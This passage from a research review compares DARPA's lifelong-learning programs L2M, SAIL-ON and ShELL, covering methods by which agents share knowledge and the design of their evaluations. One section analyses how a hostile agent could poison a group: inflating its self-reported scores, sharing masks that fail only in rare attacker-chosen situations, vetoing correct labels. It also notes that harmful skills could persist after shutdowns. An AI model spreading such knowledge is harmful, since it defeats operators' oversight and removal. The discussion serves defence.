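3. It asks the agent with the highest score for its mask.
4. That agent sends the mask, and the first agent goes on training from there.

The researchers tested groups of 4 and 12 agents against a single agent on 16 tasks in a maze of branching paths. The performance advantage peaked early in training at about the number of agents, then shrank as the single agent caught up. For most target scores above about 30 percent, the time advantage was larger than the number of agents, which is more than dividing the work would give. The gains were smaller in a different grid world with only three tasks, but the group of 12 kept learning there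 where both the single agent and the group of 4 got stuck.

L2M's testers had switched off an agent's learning to test it, but doing this in a group would disturb the other agents. Nath and colleagues instead added an agent that could collect everyone's masks but did not learn or answer requests. Its scores measured what the whole group knew, whereas an ordinary member had masks only for the tasks it had met.

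The method worked well over poor connections, which matters to DARPA. When simulated failures cut queries by 95 percent, the average agent still received 16 masks, down from 28, because it kept learning and asked again later. The group's performance hardly fell until communication stopped completely.

These experiments ran on a single server, apart from a small trial with four agents in two countries. They relied on an "oracle" that gave each agent the correct label for its task, which a robot in unfamiliar terrain would not have. In a follow-up, *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025), agents find related tasks by comparing samples of what they saw, what they did and what reward they got. They then request masks from peers that have similar tasks and higher scores, and blend those masks with their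 own. On 28 maze tasks, agents that didn't communicate failed an average of 18, and agents that did failed two. Agents in easy mazes had helped agents in mazes so deep that they had almost no chance of finding the reward by luck. But each agent had only one task, so the experiment tested sharing but not lifelong learning.

Le and colleagues criticize SKILL and the 2023 mask method for requiring every agent to have the same backbone and for ignoring communication overhead. The backbone criticism is fair, because an army that buys robots from several suppliers, or upgrades half of them, could not use either method as it stands. But Ge and colleagues did count the bytes for SKILL, so the communication criticism is unfair to that method.

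### Learning from peers that may be wrong

Agents that exchange answers instead of weights need less in common. *Distributed Multi-Agent Lifelong Learning* (Tarale, Rietman and Siegelmann, 2025) presents one such method, PEEPLL. When an agent is unsure what an image shows, it asks its peers, and those that are confident reply with a label. The agent drops a label if any peer that has learned that class disagrees, then chooses the remaining label whose supporters are most confident on average. It learns from the labels it accepts while rehearsing stored examples to prevent forgetting.

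In the tests, one agent learned new classes from 19 peers. Each peer knew five to ten classes and was right about them 75 to 85 percent of the time. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, the filter raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 55 to 84 percent. The learner reached 31.3 percent accuracy, slightly higher than the 29.2 percent reached by an agent given the correct label for every image.

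Oddly, partly wrong labels worked better than correct ones. Tarale and colleagues suggest that a wrong label often names a similar class, which gives the agent some early information about classes it will encounter later. The advantage was small, though, and both agents misclassified more than two thirds of the test images. The method also still depends on human labeling, because the peers had learned their classes from labeled images.

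### Can a group keep out bad knowledge?

The peers in PEEPLL made unintentional mistakes, but Soltoggio and colleagues also worry about deliberate attacks, in which an agent spreads knowledge designed to deceive. They warn that a group could pass on an unethical or illicit skill before people can intervene, and that shutting down some agents may not remove it. With no central authority, it may also be unclear who is responsible.

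They reply that agents could share knowledge only within a trusted group, test what they receive before using it, and check that it fits their objectives. They also see decentralization as a safeguard. Many independent agents with different goals could form a "democracy of AI", in which one agent's failure does less damage than the failure of a central model that controls everything.

Decentralization helps against breakdowns because there is no central server whose loss would stop the learning. Soltoggio and colleagues also count it as a strength that new agents can recover lost knowledge from the survivors, but a harmful skill would survive a shutdown the same way. The methods so far also lack the diversity these researchers rely on. SKILL's agents all become identical once they have shared everything. With masks, every agent with the same task requests the highest-scoring mask, so a single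 flawed one could spread to all of them. A fault in the common backbone would affect every agent from the start.

Testing knowledge before use is the more promising idea, but the existing checks are weak. In the 2023 mask method, agents report their own scores, so a hostile agent could claim a perfect score and be chosen first every time. A receiver could try the mask on its own task first, which would expose a useless mask but probably not one that works normally and fails only in a rare situation chosen by the attacker. PEEPLL's filter still let through wrong answers 16 percent of the time without attackers, and a hostile peer could veto correct answers by claiming to know a class.

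Checks also take time, which reduces the advantage of sharing. In the example with ten tasks, if each agent spent an hour testing each of the nine skills it received, the group would need 21 hours instead of 12, and the speedup would fall from 8.3 to 4.8. A test of whether a skill works would also not catch a skill that is harmful because it works, such as a way to break into computers. To reject such a skill, an agent would need a reliable test of whether it ought to have it, and none of these experiments included one.

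Soltoggio and colleagues also suggest labeling knowledge and keeping it in separate modules, so that people can see what an agent has learned. SKILL suits this approach because an operator could delete one head without affecting the others. Keeping knowledge separate would be harder with the 2025 mask method, in which an agent periodically merges the masks it has received into its own. After several rounds of merging and sharing, an operator who found a dangerous behavior might be unable to tell which agent it came from, or to remove it without also removing what the agent had learned for itself.

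## People, methods and disagreements across the three programs

Ted Senator managed all three programs in 2021. He joined DARPA's Defense Sciences Office in August 2018, according to DARPA's *Mr. Ted Senator*, and launched SAIL-ON the next year. Military & Aerospace Electronics identified him as ShELL's manager in July 2021, and the agenda of DARPA's October 2021 workshop lists him as L2M's manager. The table shows some of the people who worked on more than one program.

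| Person | L2M | SAIL-ON | ShELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Senator | Later program manager | Program manager | Program manager |
| Hava Siegelmann | First program manager | | Co-author of the perspective paper |
| Andrea Soltoggio | Co-author of the evaluation paper | | Lead author of the perspective paper |
| Soheil Kolouri | Co-author of the evaluation paper | | Project leader, co-author of the perspective paper |
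| Eric Eaton | Co-author of the evaluation paper | | Co-author of the perspective paper |
| Peter Stone | Co-author of the evaluation paper | | Co-author of the perspective paper |

Six people worked on both the evaluation paper by Baker and colleagues and the perspective paper by Soltoggio and colleagues, which has 30 authors. They are the four researchers in the table plus Eseoghene Ben-Iwhiwhu and Kyle Vedder. Kolouri's ShELL project received $1 million, the most DARPA would pay for one proposal. He led it with Hamed Pirsiavash of the University of California, Davis, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt engineer leads DARPA project to enable AI machines* (2021).

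SAIL-ON seems to have drawn on different researchers. No one who wrote the four SAIL-ON papers in the special issue that Holder and colleagues introduce appears on either author list. But those papers come from only three of the ten agent teams and one of the six evaluation teams, so the overlap may be larger.

### Which program grew out of which

ShELL grew out of L2M. In a solicitation reprinted by Intelligence Community News, DARPA wrote that ShELL "extends current LL [lifelong learning] approaches" to large numbers of agents. DARPA planned to compare agents that shared experience with ordinary lifelong learners on forward and backward transfer, two of L2M's measures. It also asked for a measure of "task recovery", which is close to the recovery measure that L2M's evaluation team dropped.

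L2M researchers had also begun working on small devices. At the 2021 workshop, Angel Yanguas-Gil of Argonne National Laboratory presented learning circuits modeled on insect brains, which run on about a milliwatt. In his example, a circuit learned to classify radio signals, and its processing component needed only about 2,000 to 5,000 transistors. ShELL added research on what information such devices should share with each other.

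SAIL-ON ran alongside L2M as a largely separate program. When the Defense Sciences Office issued the SAIL-ON solicitation in March 2019, Siegelmann was running L2M from the Information Innovation Office (DARPA, 2019). SAIL-ON had its own research question, its own tests and mostly different methods. L2M and ShELL teams mainly trained neural networks and looked for ways to protect or exchange what the networks had learned. The SAIL-ON agents in the special issue relied much more on planning with an explicit model of the world. Holder and colleagues, including Senator, mention the other two programs when discussing future directions, because open-world agents will also need to avoid forgetting and to share knowledge.

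Some of the best results in all three programs came from systems that stayed mostly fixed and learned by changing only a small part. HYDRA changed one number in its model of CartPole. SKILL's agents trained a small head on a frozen network. The Pennsylvania group in L2M reduced forgetting by building each task's policy from shared components, and Eaton, a member of that group, later found with Le and Hussing that small modules were also the best thing for agents to share. The drawback is that designers have to decide in advance which part may change, as NovPhy's moved slingshot showed.

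### Can lifelong learning handle sudden novelty?

Holder and colleagues treat lifelong learning as one way of adapting to change, but say the change it handles is "typically more gradual" and stays within the agent's abilities. Open-world agents often have to respond immediately and may have no time for reinforcement learning, which typically takes millions of attempts. The CartPole experiment supports this view, since HYDRA soon recovered after the cart was made heavier and the deep Q-network did not, even with far more practice.

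Bing Liu, Gyuhak Kim and colleagues see a closer connection between novelty detection and continual learning, arguing that each depends on the other. In a paper in the special issue, they extend continual learning to image classifiers that encounter unknown classes. Liu's 2018 book with Zhiyuan Chen, *Lifelong Machine Learning*, already had a chapter on open-world learning.

Suppose a classifier learns cats and dogs first, then cars and trucks. When it sees a new image, nobody tells it which of the two tasks the image belongs to. Its probability for "cat" is therefore a product:

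P(cat) = P(the image belongs to the first task) × P(cat, given the first task)

If the classifier gives a picture of a cat a 0.9 probability of belonging to the first task and, within that task, a 0.8 probability of being a cat rather than a dog, P(cat) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If it cannot tell the tasks apart and gives each a probability of 0.5, P(cat) falls to 0.40, even though it still distinguishes cats from dogs equally well. To identify the task more reliably, the part trained on cats and dogs has to detect that a truck is unlike anything in its training, which is novelty detection. SKILL had this problem when it mistook one cartoon for another.

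Novelty detection also depends on learning without forgetting. If a classifier detects a new kind of animal but cannot learn it, it will flag that animal as novel every time. If it learns the new animal but forgets the old ones, it will soon flag those as novel too.

L2M had one group working along these lines, Teledyne Scientific, whose system tracked its own uncertainty and used it to control when and how much to learn. According to the company's slides for DARPA's workshop, a simulated drone learned to avoid new kinds of obstacles and to recognize new objects without human labels, but the slides give no figures for how quickly it adapted. In a recycling task with 27 classes of objects, Teledyne's classifier reached 88.1 percent accuracy, compared with 64.0 percent for a standard network.

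Kim and Liu's argument is convincing for classifiers, but it doesn't show that a lifelong learner can adapt within a few attempts. It also doesn't carry over directly to games, where SAIL-ON's evaluators found that agents could perform well after a change without detecting it accurately. Holder and colleagues are right about the speed of most methods that learn by adjusting a network's weights. They are less convincing if they mean that sudden change falls outside lifelong learning, because L2M's definition required a system to keep performing through rapid changes, although the program never managed to measure this.

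Neither program's tests could settle the matter. L2M's tests gave agents long practice, and a SAIL-ON trial ended in the changed world, so an agent could succeed even if it had forgotten how to act in the old one. A better trial would make gravity stronger for 20 levels, return it to normal, introduce a different hidden change, and then bring back the strong gravity. Evaluators could use SAIL-ON's measures after each change and L2M's performance maintenance measure whenever an old condition returned. A lifelong learner should recover faster the second time gravity becomes stronger, while an agent that overwrites its model with every repair would have to search for the same repair again.

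### Who should design the test?

Baker and colleagues report that L2M's research teams worked with the evaluation team to define the conditions of lifelong learning and the scenarios, protocol and metrics used to test the research teams' own systems. They thank working groups of performers for refining the definitions. Each research team also built its system for its own simulated world. According to SRI's slides, its learner was not told which task it faced or when the task changed. The designers did know the tasks, however, and HRL's slides list all six of the driving conditions in its evaluation.

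SAIL-ON hid the changes from the agents' designers as well. In the solicitation, DARPA criticized research in which "the introduced novelty is created by the researchers developing the solutions." It asked for separate proposals to build novelty generators and to build agents, and reserved a third role for a government team that would check the agents independently and run the final military test.

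The argument for L2M's approach is that researchers know their systems and can help find measures that suit them. The five groups worked on problems as different as driving and StarCraft II, so an outsider could easily have chosen a measure that was meaningless for one of them. Even with this cooperation, the thresholds required perfect retention, and only three of 18 configurations met them. The measures also helped HRL discover that its protection against forgetting was preserving bad driving.

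Researchers who report on their own systems tend to interpret the results generously. One of SRI's workshop slides lists "Positive forward and backward transfer", but its table gives backward transfer as 1.00, which means no effect on the evaluation team's scale, and performance maintenance as −3.05, which means forgetting.

HRL's slides list several measures that are missing from the final five, including one for adapting safely, called "Learn Burn", and one for the storage and retraining a system needs. Teams that help choose the measures have an obvious interest in which ones are kept, but the slides do not show that performers pushed to drop these, and there may have been good reasons for leaving them out.

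SAIL-ON only partly separated the agent designers from the evaluation teams. The designers knew the hierarchy of novelty types, and in the last phase they agreed with the evaluation teams on a language for describing novelties. So they could prepare for a change in "relations" without knowing which relation would change. Holder and colleagues admit that secrecy also made the results hard for outsiders to check.

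The two approaches can be combined, because L2M's teams focused on agreeing how to score systems, while SAIL-ON's evaluators mainly kept the content of their tests secret. Researchers and evaluators could agree on the measures, and the evaluators could then choose the changes in secret and publish them with the scores. Reviewers could inspect the test, but the evaluators would need new changes for each evaluation.

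Evaluators could measure how much secrecy matters by testing each agent both on changes its own designers had proposed and on hidden ones. The two sets would have to be equally hard. Nobody can yet calculate difficulty in advance, but evaluators could match the sets by how much they lower the performance of a baseline agent or human players. If an agent then recovered from 80 percent of its designers' changes but only 50 percent of the hidden ones, the 30-point gap would be a good estimate of how much designers' own tests overstate an agent's ability to recover.

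### Should agents learn in the field, or should a developer retrain them?

All three programs started from the view that a deployed system should not have to wait for its developer to retrain it. HRL, in its slides, calls the usual cycle of logging, retraining and updating "unacceptable". SRI adds that, in military use, a system that has to stay hidden has difficulty collecting and storing data, and an adversary who adapts keeps changing the task. Soltoggio and colleagues add that decentralization protects against failures.

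The case for central retraining is stronger than the programs' literature suggests. A developer can pool experience from the whole fleet and train on old and new data together, which avoids most forgetting. In HRL's diagram of the usual cycle, engineers also test all the core capabilities before they send out an update. An agent that changes itself in the field has no such test unless someone builds one in, and the agents in these programs often got worse at old tasks.

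Whether learning in the field or central retraining works better depends partly on how long a change lasts. Suppose a new kind of obstacle reduces a robot fleet's success rate to 40 percent. Robots that learn on their own reach 70 percent after one day and stay there. Robots that wait for the developer stay at 40 percent for 21 days, then reach 95 percent. If the obstacle disappears after three weeks, learning in the field is clearly better. If it remains, the two approaches have the same average success rate over the first 45 days, and central retraining is ahead after that. A fleet could also do both, learning locally until the update arrives.

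Agents built on large language models now combine the two in a different way. A developer trains the model centrally and its weights stay fixed, while the deployed agents keep what they learn as text and programs. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenKAGE*, tested this with groups of three agents in Minecraft, each in its own copy of the world. Each agent sets its own goals and learns as follows:

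1. In the morning, it retrieves relevant knowledge, plans its day and acts by writing short programs.
2. At dawn the next day, it reviews what happened. Personal memories, such as where it left a chest, stay private. General lessons, and programs that work as reusable skills, go into a part of its memory that others can use.
3. New skills become available to the other agents immediately. Nobody rewrites another agent's code, and only its author can revise or withdraw it.
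4. Every two days, a language model merges the agents' written lessons into a shared graph. It combines duplicates and tries to resolve contradictions, for example by noting that one lesson holds by day and another at night.

The researchers ran each version ten times for 30 game days, so each row of the table covers 30 agents. All the agents in the table use the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Obsidian and the Nether, a dangerous second world, are the hardest goals, and both require a long chain of tools and materials.

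| Version | Deaths per agent | Got diamond tools | Got obsidian | Entered the Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| No sharing | 17.4 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Sharing lessons without merging them | 17.6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| No lasting memory, reviews or skills | 27.9 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Deaths fell from 27.9 to 17.4 without any sharing, so most of the improvement in survival came from agents learning from their own experience. Sharing may have helped with the hardest goals, but the difference, six agents against two, could easily be due to chance. Agents that shared unmerged lessons did no better than agents that shared nothing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that repeated accounts of the same failure crowded out the practical rule an agent needed. ShELL's first question was also what agents should share and what they should ignore.

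The results also varied with the language model. With all four models tested, deaths fell and some OpenKAGE agents reached obsidian, which none of the 120 agents without the knowledge components did. But with two of the models, fewer OpenKAGE agents got diamond tools. With one of these, hy4-preview, the number fell from 29 to 13.

Sharing knowledge as text removes ShELL's need for every agent to have the same network, because written lessons and programs can move between different models. Yuan and colleagues gave the knowledge from a group of DeepSeek agents to new agents that used a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Compared with agents that started with nothing, deaths per agent fell from 25.7 to 19.7, and the number that found diamonds rose from three of nine to seven of nine. People can also read a written lesson, whereas they can learn very little from a mask. But OpenKAGE accepts lessons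 that only one agent has reported, so a false one could spread.

OpenKAGE supports the view that agents can usefully learn after deployment without retraining, but it is weaker evidence for ShELL's decentralized version of that idea. The agents depend on a shared store, and the full system processes about 4.2 times as much text as the version without the knowledge components. That would be a heavy load for a small device with a poor connection. The experiment also used a single Minecraft map with unchanging rules, so it did not test the sudden, hidden changes that SAIL-ON was about. The language models' training data probably included a good deal of text about the game.

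DARPA is still interested in decentralization. Its *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) seeks collectives of different AI agents that organize themselves for long missions without a central planner. The collectives are meant to grow from 500 agents in the first phase to 5,000 and then 100,000. None of the 67 entries in the DICE reference list is recognizably a paper from L2M, SAIL-ON or ShELL.

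To settle whether agents should learn in the field, researchers would need to test the same fleet with local learning and sharing, with periodic central retraining, and with both. Each version should face the same communication limits and the same hidden changes, some lasting days and others months. The score should cover the whole period, including the weeks spent waiting for an update, and should count the old skills agents lose and the bad lessons they spread. The central developer should be allowed to use the best large model available, since fewer changes will be new to a model with broader training.
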